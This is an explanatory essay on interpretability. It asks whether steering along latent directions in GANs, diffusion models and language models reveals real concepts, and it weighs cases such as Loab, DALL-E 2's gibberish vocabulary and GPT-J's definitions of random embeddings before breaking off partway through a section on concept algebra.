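# Do Latent Directions in Generative Models Encode Coherent Concepts?

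## What it means to perturb a generative model, and what would count as a concept

A generative model is a program that learns from a large body of examples and then produces new images or text resembling them. Its internal state is made up of vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and anyone with access to those numbers can change them while the model runs. Adding a multiple of one fixed vector, called a latent direction, might make the people in a set of generated portraits look older, or turn a story toward weddings whatever its opening line. Some directions change the output in a consistent way that nobody has a word for.

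Researchers treat latent directions as evidence of what a model has learned. They therefore need to distinguish unnamed changes that reflect a pattern the model learned from its data from changes that only corrupt the image or sentence, though the two can look alike.

### How three kinds of model turn vectors into output

A computer represents an image as a vector. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) describes a colour picture as an array of height by width by three numbers, with one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A picture 1,024 pixels square has about 3.1 million numbers, and an image generator has to produce all of them from a much shorter description.

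*Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* (2019) explains that a generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts, which engineers train jointly. A generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator starts from a latent code z, a vector of random numbers, and each new z gives a new image. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a face generator whose z holds 512 numbers. A small network converts z into w, a second vector of the same size, which sets the strength of image features at every layer of the generator. The coarse layers control pose and face shape, while the finest mostly control colour. Other GANs also take a class vector y, which selects a category such as kitchen or lake. An experimenter can perturb z, w, y or the activations (the intermediate numbers)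 inside any layer.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a diffusion model as starting from noise and removing it in steps, refining coarse structures into fine details. To train the model, engineers add known amounts of noise to real images and fit a network to predict that noise. In Stable Diffusion this network is a U-Net, which squeezes a compressed version of the picture through a narrow middle layer and expands it again. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the prompt enters through cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture draw on the words. Early searches for editing directions used the narrow middle layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a later shift from U-Nets to transformers, the architecture behind language models. In transformers, researchers can search for directions in the activations of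 the layers instead.

The prompt can also be perturbed. It reaches the network as embeddings, which are vectors that represent words or pieces of words. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk et al., 2026) perturbs the embedding of a single word and leaves the network unchanged. The paper stresses that a prompt selects a distribution of images and the random noise determines which one appears. For example, "An image of an elf" may produce a Christmas helper or a majestic immortal. Comparing images from before and after a perturbation therefore reveals little unless both runs start from the same noise.

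A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It converts each token of the prompt to an embedding, which becomes the first value of the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The model decodes the final value into a probability for every possible next token. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) studied models including GPT-2-XL, whose residual stream has 1,600 numbers per token. To make a direction, Turner and colleagues ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the stream at one layer each time, and took the difference. Adding that difference to a run on the prompt "I hate you because" changed the continuation from disgust to a declaration of love.

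### The operation, with numbers

For a GAN, the original image and the perturbed one are

$$x = G(z; y), \qquad x^* = G(z + \alpha d; y)$$

where G is the generator, d the latent direction and α the steering strength. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, gave every d a length of 1 and set α to 6. In a language model the same step replaces the residual stream h with h + αv. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, applied this one formula to both kinds of output, in models that generate images and text from shared weights.

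Values of α can't be compared across papers without knowing the lengths of the vectors they scale. Turner and colleagues report that typical strengths stay below 15, but their vectors are raw differences, not normalized to a fixed length. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) sets the scale relative to the model's own activity, so that α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical token's residual stream and α = 4 adds one four times as long. It also describes a random-direction control, made by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the result to length 1.

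Suppose a residual stream had only two numbers. One prompt puts it at (3, 4), another at (1, 6), and the direction v is (1, 0). Adding αv with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and (3, 6), which are still clearly different. With α = 50, the states become (53, 4) and (51, 6). Transformers rescale the stream before using it, so the proportions between the numbers matter more than their size. Rescaled to length 1, the original states are (0.60, 0.80) and (0.16, 0.99), while the states at α = 50 are (1.00, 0.08) and (0.99, 0.12), so the larger perturbation nearly erases the difference between the prompts.

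*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that the same thing happens in a full-sized transformer. As α grows without limit, the output stops depending on the prompt and depends only on v.

### Three explanations of a striking output

When moving along a latent direction changes many different outputs in the same strange way, the simplest explanation is that the direction encodes a coherent concept, meaning a pattern that recurs in data and that the model represents. If so, the direction should give portraits, landscapes and interiors the same quality, that quality should also appear in ordinary, unperturbed data, and a different direction should produce a different quality.

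Perturbing a model can damage its output. A large enough step takes the internal state off the data manifold, the region that the model's states occupy in ordinary use, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers this as one hypothesis for why steered text becomes incoherent. Damage of some kind is common. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text had a mean coherence score of 49.3, against about 88 for text from ordinary prompting. If damage explains a perturbation's effect, many unrelated directions should do similar harm, the harm should grow with α, and its details should vary from one starting point to the next.

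A viewer's sense that an image has hidden meaning is weak evidence that a perturbation has revealed a concept rather than damaged the output. *Visual Indeterminacy in GAN Art* (Hertzmann, 2019) uses the term "visual indeterminacy" for GAN images that seem to show a real scene but whose contents viewers can't identify. Hertzmann hypothesizes that the generator arranges objects and textures without firm boundaries, so that parts of different things merge, "like filling in a coloring book where none of the outlines are closed". These images occur without any perturbation of the model, so they are not degraded output in the strict sense, but they show that people can be fascinated by an image and keep trying to interpret it when there is no concept behind it.

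Fallback output is the most misleading of the three because it is consistent. A model produces it when its perturbed state carries no usable information, and most models have some such default. In StyleGAN, the centre of the space of w vectors produces a sort of average face. Engineers who train diffusion models randomly omit the prompt from some examples, as *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes, so the network also learns to make images without a prompt. The average internal state of the small language model in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) decodes to commas and words like "and" and "the".

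*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) provides the clearest case of fallback output. Lederman and Mahowald added vectors for 821 different concepts to the residual streams of two large language models and asked each model what the injected thought was about. When the model Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. Someone who had tested a single vector and repeatedly seen "apple" might have concluded that the vector encoded apples. A fallback output appears regardless of the direction injected, so testing other directions, including random ones, can expose it.

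The effect of a direction can need different explanations at different strengths. A modest push may express a concept, while a harder push in the same direction may make the sentence incoherent. In the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived, an output can ignore the prompt without being a fallback. When they steered toward joy at α = 200, the prompt no longer shaped the output, but the most likely next tokens still related to joy and included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

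### Five tests

No single observation decides between these explanations. Five tests, taken together, come close:

1. The same change appears from many different starting points.
2. The change is selective, leaving most of the output as it was.
3. The change grows smoothly as steering strength rises.
4. The direction is active on ordinary, unperturbed data that share the pattern.
5. People or instruments outside the model can confirm that the pattern exists.

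The first requirement is that a direction's effect repeats across inputs, because otherwise there is nothing to explain, however large the effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies directions in language models along which tiny steps cause large but erratic changes in behaviour that differ from input to input. Steering along them reversed the intended behaviour in 53 to 100% of cases, depending on the condition.

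At very high α, though, getting the same result from many starting points is weak evidence that a direction encodes a concept, because the starting point no longer affects the result and any direction would pass. The evidence is stronger when the starting points differ widely, and those in Zeng and colleagues' work differ unusually widely. They built a vector from pairs of formal and colloquial sentences, added it to a model while it was generating images, and got more formal clothing and interiors. Across eight other concepts in their best model, vectors taken from text had, on average, 84% as much effect on images as vectors taken from images. Left versus right barely transferred.

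A direction's selectivity has to be judged against the effect of random directions, which differs between models. In the GAN that Schwettmann and colleagues used, random directions tend to alter many visual features at once, so a direction that changes only the weather stands out. In the diffusion model whose word embeddings Skierś and colleagues perturbed, random directions do very little. For pictures of cats, they moved the image by 0.068 on a scale of perceptual distance, compared with 0.230 for directions found by the researchers' method. A visible effect is therefore enough to distinguish a direction from a random one in this model, but not to show that it is selective. To test selectivity, Skierś and colleagues had a second model rate the changes between paired images from 1 to 5. The intended attribute scored about 4.8, while composition, background and style each scored below 2.

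A concept's presence grows smoothly with α only up to a point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the presence of a concept in text mostly follows an S-shaped curve as α rises. Their theory suggests an intermediate strength at which the concept is strong and the choice of words has not yet collapsed onto a few tokens. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, concepts in text peaked at 0.4 of the range of strengths tried, where fluency was about three quarters of its normal level. Fluency collapsed beyond that, so a concept that fades at high strength has not failed the test. Damage to the output also grows with α, so the test is useful only if what grows stays recognisably the same.

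In the fourth test, an experimenter runs the model on ordinary text or images, without perturbing it, and measures how far each internal state already points along v. In the two-number example, the state (3, 4) scores 3 and the state (1, 6) scores 1. If the highest-scoring examples share the pattern that steering produces, the model uses the direction in its normal operation. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites internal states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Both this test and steering are necessary because internal scores and visible effects do not always change together. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), steering shifted the score for a mathematical concept by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge comparing the texts answered "same" in 95 to 98% of cases.

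A quirk of one network could pass all the tests so far. Confirmation from outside requires evidence that the pattern exists in the world. For example, people who have never seen the steered outputs might be able to sort real photographs or sentences by it, or a separate measuring instrument might detect it. This is the hardest test to run and the one researchers most often skip.

### Why a name is not a test

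Being able to describe what a direction shows should not be a sixth requirement, because people will describe almost anything, and a fluent description is evidence of little more than a visible change. Schwettmann and colleagues asked crowdworkers to describe the changes made by 600 random directions, with ten descriptions for each, and the workers used 2,316 distinct words. For 600 directions that the researchers had chosen carefully, workers used 3,156. On a measure of how far different workers' descriptions agreed in meaning, the chosen directions scored 0.393 and the random ones 0.375.

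The lack of a name proves just as little. Skierś and colleagues concede that some of the directions they found have no clear interpretation, and any of the three explanations could account for those. An unnamed concept here means a coherent concept for which people have no ready word or short phrase. Zeng and colleagues remark that almost any concept has words associated with it, which is true in the looser sense that most things can be described in a paragraph.

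That narrower kind is easy to miss. Turner and colleagues began with a pair of words, and Zeng and colleagues with pairs of contrasting sentences or edited images, so neither method can find a direction that nobody thought to look for. Schwettmann and colleagues criticize earlier work on GANs for the same reason, because a predetermined list of concepts limited what anyone could learn about the model. For lake scenes, they found less than 75% as many distinct concepts in a GAN trained on one image collection as in a GAN trained on another, and they suggest that the first collection may have contained less varied scenes. This comparison leaves out any concepts the annotators had no words for.

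## Strange outputs found by chance

People found several well-known candidates for unnamed concepts by accident, without being limited to a predetermined list. Like medical case reports, which describe a single unusual patient, these findings are worth taking seriously but have no comparison group.

In the image cases below, people changed only the prompt. They didn't add a vector to the model's internal state, so there is no latent direction to inspect and usually no steering strength to vary. But the model converts a strange prompt into a vector, so most of the five tests still apply.

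### Loab

In April 2022 the artist Steph Maj Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite (2022), was experimenting with negative prompt weights, which push an image generator away from a text. The prompt "Brando::-1", meaning the opposite of Marlon Brando, produced a logo with a city skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando, and entered "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". The program returned several pictures of what looked like the same older woman, with a devastated expression and red triangles on her cheeks. According to IFLScience's *Loab*, the woman's name, Loab, came from lettering the program also produced.

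Swanson then used the woman's picture as an input alongside other images. Combining it with a friend's image of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels produced scenes of extreme gore. Versions of the woman kept appearing as Swanson combined the results with more images, and in September Swanson described her in a viral thread as "an emergent island in the latent space".

This persistence is the weakest part of the evidence. Read, in an essay also titled *Loab*, finds it unsurprising that bits of a creepy-looking woman survive when her image is one of the inputs, and notes that many of the unsettling figures in the thread don't look much like her. Swanson also wrote that an image's "Loabness" is undeniable even after the red cheeks and other important features are gone, and it is hard to see what picture could fail that criterion. The descendants therefore don't count as separate starting points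 for the first test, which leaves only one, a text prompt.

Her appearance from text alone is more interesting. At each step, a typical diffusion model predicts the noise once with the prompt (p) and once without it (∅), and combines the two:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\varnothing + w(\varepsilon_p - \varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

A positive weight w moves the picture towards the prompt. With w = −1, the model starts from what it would make without a prompt and moves away from the text. If Swanson's program worked this way, Loab is the program's unprompted output pushed away from skyline logos. The opposite of a flat outdoor graphic with lettering could plausibly be a photographic portrait taken indoors, and the first picture Swanson posted is one. *'Haunted' AI* (Pfefferkorn and Sunde, 2023) describes a reddened face with long dark hair and a stubbled jaw in front of a blurred room. Pfefferkorn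 and Sunde consider the figure highly androgynous, so even "woman" is partly Swanson's interpretation.

To explain why one person kept appearing, Read cites Matthew Skala's geometric argument that many starting points in a space share only a few farthest points. In a rectangular room, for example, the point farthest from you is always one of the four corners. Negating very different prompts might likewise lead to the same few images. Skala concedes that this doesn't explain why the endpoint is Loab in particular, except that it has to look like something.

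One could test Skala's account by negating a hundred unrelated phrases and counting how often Loab appears. If she appears for many of them, she is a fallback output. If only the skyline logo produces her, her appearance needs a more specific explanation. Swanson's thread describes one such prompt at one weight and gives no count.

Other people could not run the test on the same model, because Swanson never named it. Vice's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images* quotes Swanson as saying only that Loab exists in several models. In *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1*, Blursed, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried the published prompt without success. The program there ignored the negative weight and drew the logo, so the failure is not evidence for or against Loab.

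*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Fraser gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a neutral prompt for a studio portrait of a woman and a negative prompt describing Marilyn Monroe's features. Seven of the ten images contained a detectable face, and face-recognition software gave pairs of them an average similarity of only 0.071, so the same person did not recur. When Fraser also asked for the opposite features, such as slicked black hair and sunken eyes, the similarity rose to 0.287 and the faces became anatomically distorted. This isn't a replication of Swanson's work, because Fraser's prompts all had a positive part and Swanson's had none, but it suggests that negation by itself doesn't always produce a recurring character.

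### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 tended to fill signs and subtitles with gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, proposed that the model associated this gibberish with particular concepts. They prompted it with "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", then used the gibberish in the picture as a new prompt. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer phrase beginning "Contarra ccetnxniams" produced bugs or pests about half the time, and otherwise mostly other animals. When they joined the bird and bug phrases with the word "eating", some of the images showed birds eating bugs.

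On the first test, repetition across contexts, the bird phrase did much better than the bug phrase. When Daras and Dimakis varied the artistic style, the bird phrase kept producing flying creatures, though these were sometimes insects. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* reports that the researcher Benjamin Hilton got sea creatures and rocks when he added "3D render" to the bug phrase. Hilton conceded that the bird phrase gave birds every time. Daras replied that the vocabulary seemed robust in easy prompts and sometimes in neutral ones, but not in hard ones. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* covers both sides of the exchange. Daras and Dimakis had warned that robust phrases are hard to find and that some of the gibberish gives random images.

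The birds probably weren't a fallback that DALL-E 2 draws whenever a prompt carries no information. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* points out that DALL-E 2 can't reject a meaningless prompt and always draws something. But a fallback should have produced birds for other gibberish too, and those prompts gave vegetables, seafood or nothing consistent.

Spelling is the better explanation. DALL-E 2 splits an unfamiliar word into familiar tokens, which a text encoder turns into vectors. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) observed that the bird phrase shares tokens with the beginnings of *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of two bird families, and suggested that this explains at least part of the effect.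 This is compatible with Daras and Dimakis's earlier conjecture that CLIP's vector for the phrase is close to its vector for "bird", since shared tokens are one reason the vectors might be close.

Millière then showed that nonsense words built from meaningful fragments of real words can produce the intended images. "Uccoisegeljaros", which combines pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds", produced images of birds in DALL-E 2. Other strings had no meaningful parts and only resembled a type of word. "Woldenbüchel", for example, produced views of what looked like a German or Austrian village.

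Such words don't always transfer between models. "Farpapmaripterling", which Millière built from words for "butterfly", produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, a smaller model with a different architecture and tokenizer. "Voiscellpajaraux" produced birds in DALL-E 2 but houses in DALL-E mini. The houses looked French, so Millière suggests that the smaller model may have responded to the French look of the whole string. If so, one string can evoke different concepts depending on which of its properties a model responds to.

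The hidden vocabulary therefore passes part of the first test, and it passes the fifth trivially because birds exist outside the model. The third test doesn't apply, because a phrase is either in the prompt or not. Daras and Dimakis could not run the fourth because they had no access to the model's internal states. In any case, they found a new string for a concept that already has a name, not an unnamed concept.

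### Two hundred invented words

In a second experiment, Fraser counted the failures, which isn't possible with chance discoveries. The experiment began with another internet find, "crungus", a nonsense word that in 2022 repeatedly produced the same distinctive creature when people typed it into image generators. Fraser suspected that the word's sounds were responsible. English has sound clusters with loose associations, called phonesthemes, such as the *gl-* in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter".

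Fraser built candidate words by joining one of ten openings (such as *cr-* and *sn-*), one of ten middles (such as *-udge-* and *-oom-*) and one of eight endings (such as *-oid* and *-ix*), then discarded real English words and kept 200 strings of five to nine letters. The comparison groups were 100 pronounceable strings without these clusters, such as "diwoz", 50 strings of consonants, and four known words, including "crungus". Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 images for each string from the same 16 noise samples, for a total of 5,664 images. Nobody had trained the model on the new words, although researchers can deliberately teach a model a word that way.

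Fraser scored each word with Purity@1, the fraction of the word's 16 images whose most similar image, among all the others in the experiment, was produced by the same word. The measure compares images using the vectors that CLIP computes for them.

| Strings | Number | Mean Purity@1 | Median | Scoring 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from English sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 |
| Random but pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 |
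| Consonants only | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Known words | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 1 |

The averages of 0.371 and 0.209 correspond to about six images in sixteen and about three in sixteen, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The measure usefully penalises a shared fallback output. If fifty words all produced the same default character, most images would have their nearest neighbour under some other word, and all fifty words would score low. A high score means that a word's images resemble each other and differ from those of other words.

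However, even the strings of consonants showed some consistency, averaging roughly fifty times the score of about 0.003 expected if neighbours were matched at random. A perfect score is also not a reliable sign that a word names a concept. The string "wtxmtb" scored 1.0, but "mushroom" was the only known word to do so, and "goblin" and "crungus" both scored lower.

Seven of the constructed words scored 1.0, and Fraser searched for real-world sources for each. Fraser ruled out "skogum", which produced forests, because *skog* is Swedish for forest. Fraser also ruled out "drudgea", "groomus" and "crashor", the last because it contains the English word "crash". The remaining three were "snudgeoid", which produced humanoid robots, "crashax", which produced dune buggies, and "broomix", which produced characters in the style of Franco-Belgian comics. Fraser found no trace of these three words on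 the web, but acknowledges that the billions of captions in the training data might still contain them.

The exclusions aren't consistent. "Crashax" contains "crash", as "crashor" does, and "broomix" contains "broom", as "groomus" contains "groom". Applied consistently, the rule would leave only "snudgeoid", which contains "nudge", a word with no obvious connection to robots. The three remaining words are also only 1.5% of the 200, while one of the 50 consonant strings, or 2%, got a perfect score. Fraser attributes the "wtxmtb" result to a coincidence of tokenization, which could also explain the results for the three words.

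The difference between the averages is the stronger result, but its cause is unclear. Stable Diffusion receives words as text, so their sound can matter only through spelling, and endings like *-oid* and *-us* are meaningful pieces of written English that the random strings lack. Fraser's explanations of single words are also easy to construct after the fact. Fraser links the *-ix* of "broomix" to Asterix and calls it "arguably the strongest single phonestheme", yet words ending in *-ix* had the lowest average of all eight endings.

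The three words have passed one of the five tests, since they keep producing the same kind of image when the noise changes. Fraser tried them only in a bare prompt ("a snudgeoid") and only in one model, with no human judges. The CLIP model that scored the images also supplies Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder. The words produced images of robots and dune buggies, which already have names.

### Definitions of vectors that match no word

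The remaining case does involve a perturbed internal state. In *Mapping the semantic void*, Matthew Watkins (writing as mwatkins, 2023) was studying how the language model GPT-J represents spelling. GPT-J represents each of its 50,257 tokens as an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Subtracting a first-letter direction from the embedding of "hatred" could stop the model from identifying H as the word's first letter, and Watkins wanted to know whether the model would still define the word correctly. It did after small steps, but larger steps made the definition circular, and at 40 times the basic step GPT-J defined the word as "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Random directions had the same kind of effect, so it wasn't specific to the first-letter direction.

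Watkins then replaced the word's embedding in the prompt with a random vector and had GPT-J complete the sentence "A typical definition of … is". The themes depended on the vector's distance from the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings. At the centroid, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". Around distance 1, where nearly all real tokens lie, most definitions still concerned members of groups, with some about power or states of being. Animals appeared at about 1.2 and plants at 2.4. Between roughly 2 and 200, many definitions described small round things, holes, or yellowish-white objects. Beyond 500, the definitions returned to members of groups.

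Watkins tentatively called this a primitive ontology, arranged in shells around the centroid, but admitted having no idea what it meant. Alternatively, the model may have produced fallback output, in this case text that is likely in a definition when the word is unspecified.

Part of the apparent structure is ordinary geometry. In replies to *Mapping the semantic void*, several readers explained that random points in thousands of dimensions lie in a thin shell around any reference point, and Watkins accepted that training hadn't created the shells. Another reader, Joseph Miller, pointed to layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's vectors. This explains some of the pattern. Test vectors very near the centroid are practically identical, while rescaling those far away leaves only a random direction.

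Rescaling can't fully explain these outputs, though. The centroid is only about 1.7 from the origin, so by distance 20 a test vector points within about 5 degrees of its final direction, and definitions should change little after that. But with a slightly different prompt, definitions beginning "a person who is a member of" grew from more than half at distance 1,000 to more than three quarters at 10,000. This is probably because each layer adds its results to the unscaled vector. An addition of ordinary size barely moves a vector thousands of units long, so later layers can't build up a meaning for the supposed word.

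The best evidence for a fallback output came from Watkins's follow-up, *What's up with all the non-Mormons* (2024), in which Watkins left the quotation marks in the prompt empty and altered no vector. GPT-4's base model, the version without training as an assistant, defined the empty string as "A person who is not a member of the clergy". When its word choice was made more random, it also gave definitions about small round pieces of metal and objects with a hole through them. Two models from the Pythia family defined the empty string as a person outside the Mormon church, in the same words that eight of the sixteen models Watkins tested had used for random vectors. Watkins took this to rule out layer normalisation as the main cause. The result counts at least as strongly against the idea of an ontology in embedding space, because the themes appear even when nobody has placed a vector in that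 space.

"Glitch tokens", which rarely appear in training data, support the same interpretation. Training had barely moved their embeddings from their random starting values. GPT-3 defined one of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp", as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture". The default also seems to depend on the model's training data. When a reader of *What's up with all the non-Mormons* asked cosmo-1b, a model trained mostly on synthetic text, to define the empty string, it gave a mathematical definition, "the set of all functions from X to Y".

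Another reader suggested that a fallback can get as specific as Mormons because the model always chooses a likely next word. "A person who is not a member of the" is vague, but once "Church of" follows, few common endings remain. A further comment proposed that self-contradictory definitions such as "a thing that is not a thing" arise when attention to the supposed word yields no distinguishing property, so the model repeats a noun it has just used. If that is right, blocking the model's attention to the earlier noun should produce a sensible definition.

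Near the centroid, the themes change with the wording of the prompt, which suggests that they don't belong to that region of the space. When Watkins began the prompt with "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions at distance 0.1 became "to be" or "to become", and the theme of group membership disappeared. Farther from the centroid, the themes under different prompts overlapped heavily.

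The results at middle distances are harder to explain. A fallback wouldn't obviously make animals appear before plants, or make definitions most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region of real tokens. Perhaps vectors there carry weak hints of particular words, so the output would mix fallback and real content. One commenter guessed that such distances are typical of concepts that take several tokens to write. Neither idea has direct support yet. At very large distances, a third explanation, degraded output, fits some models. The definitions from two versions of GPT-2 and the three largest Pythia models broke down into nonsense and stray typography.

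Watkins's definitions pass the first test too easily, since random vectors, neglected tokens and an empty string all lead to them. They fail the second because the perturbation replaces the whole meaning instead of changing one aspect of it. They also fail the third because the theme changes as distance increases. The fourth test would require ordinary text that activates a particular direction, but Watkins sorted vectors by distance. On the fifth, many dictionary entries do begin "a person who", but this confirms a convention of dictionary writing rather than a hidden concept in GPT-J.

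### The cases nobody posted

These reports establish that inputs with no meaning to people can produce consistent output, sometimes in several models. One good case is enough to show that this happens, but finding the cause requires a comparison, such as Millière's word-building or Watkins's empty string. Both gave evidence against an unnamed concept as the cause. Nobody has published an equivalent comparison for Loab.

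A case report also can't show how unusual its subject is. Swanson had at least a thousand Loab-influenced images to choose from. Daras and Dimakis wrote that finding a robust phrase took a lot of experimentation, but they didn't say how many phrases they tried. One of Fraser's 50 consonant strings gave perfectly consistent images for no known reason, which suggests a rate of roughly 2%, though an estimate from one hit is unreliable. If it is about right, a user who tries a hundred meaningless prompts has about an 87% chance of finding at least one like it, and will post that one without mentioning the others.

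## What theory allows one to infer from a direction

Inferring what a model represents from how a latent direction changes its output requires a theory of how models store concepts. Most work on steering assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores a concept as a direction in its internal space.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, write the hypothesis as an equation for an internal state h:

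$$h = \sum_{j \in J} a_j c_j, \qquad a_j > 0$$

Each c_j is the direction of one concept, and a_j is how strongly that concept is present. J is the small subset of concepts active at the time. In their example, the state for "Paris" might combine "France", "capital cities" and "art", but probably not "baseball". Researchers generally assume a model has many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can only be nearly perpendicular.

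If the equation held exactly, adding αc_j to a state would raise a_j by α and barely affect the other coefficients. A coherent concept would then pass the tests of selectivity and smooth growth because of how the model stores it.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that networks may tend to store concepts as directions because their layers consist largely of multiplications and additions, which can manipulate directions with little distortion. Directions also survive the rescaling that transformers apply to their states. Experiments also support this idea. Linear probes, which multiply each number in a state by a weight and add up the results, can detect sentiment or truthfulness, and steering along the corresponding directions changes the model's behaviour.

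Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the existing proofs cover only a model's last layer. But experimenters usually find the clearest directions and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept that a model uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformers. The weak version is hard to refute, because a defender can respond to any failure by saying that the concept tested isn't one of those with a direction. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, layer, concept and data, and whether the information is merely present in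 the state or the model uses it.

How well a probe works can depend on which concept it tests for. In one model trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The model's states did encode the board, but by whose pieces they were rather than by colour. The same could easily happen with an unnamed concept, where probes for every familiar label would find a weak signal and a probe for a description nobody has tried would find a strong one.

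Failing to find a direction for a relation doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned it, either. Lee and colleagues report that relations tend to have linear representations when their parts often appear together in training text, as countries and their capitals do. Companies and their chief executives appear together less often, and researchers found no linear representation of that relation, although models learn both relations well.

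Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers. Suppose each state of a model consists of two numbers, and an engineer doubles the first number in every state and halves the later weights applied to it, so that the model computes the same thing as before. If a steering vector and a probe both start as (1, 1), the steering vector has to become (2, 1) to have the same effect, while the probe has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same scores.

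This affects the fourth test, which uses a steering vector as a probe by measuring how far ordinary states point along it. The test assumes that the ordinary notion of length and angle is the right one, as does any comparison of two directions by the angle between them. This assumption is reasonable in the residual stream, as Mackey and colleagues argue, because transformers rescale the stream by its ordinary length before reading it.

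### Circles, spirals and gaps

Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. They call a representation irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into two independent directions, but a circle doesn't, because knowing one coordinate of a point on it narrows the other to at most two values.

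Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues showed this by intervening on the circles, which changed the models' answers. They note that a circle is still "linear" in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, but the plane has two dimensions.

A circular concept can fail the first test even though it is real. If Monday is at angle 0° on a circle of radius 1 and the other days follow at even intervals, the vector (−0.38, 0.78) moves Monday to Tuesday. Adding the same vector to Friday gives a point 1.32 from the centre, and the nearest day is Thursday rather than Saturday. Moving to the next day is a coherent operation, but no single vector performs it from every starting point.

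Steering harder along such a direction also may not produce more of the concept. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features that encode a value, such as the cosine of an angle. Tripling the state then produces a different cosine, or a number outside the range of possible cosines.

The points between the days on the weekday circle may not mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the state of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Moving the state halfway from Wednesday to Thursday in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" hardly changed the predicted hour, which is evidence that the halfway point does not mean Wednesday night. In nearly 50,000 web excerpts that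 ended in the name of a day, the states clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. A smooth path drawn through real states can therefore pass through points that correspond to no concept.

Lee and colleagues list other shapes, such as a spiral of numbers and the concentric, onion-like layers in which a recurrent network (an older kind of language model) stores a token's position. But a model doesn't always use the shape that researchers find in it. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B compares numbers largely through linear representations, although its states also contain curved ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reasonably treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

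### Concept algebra for diffusion models

*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) derives the directions of concepts in image generators from assumptions about the data. In its model of the data, a physical process produces an image, and then a person looks at it and writes a caption. The variable C stands for everything about the image that matters to the caption writer, and a concept is any variable whose value C determines, such as the artistic style or the sex of the person shown. Whether pixel 14 is red is not a concept in this sense, because C does not determine it.

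A prompt assigns a probability to each value of a concept. For example, Stable Diffusion almost always produces a man for "a portrait of a mathematician", but a mixture of men and women for "a person".

To represent a prompt x, Wang and colleagues use the score:

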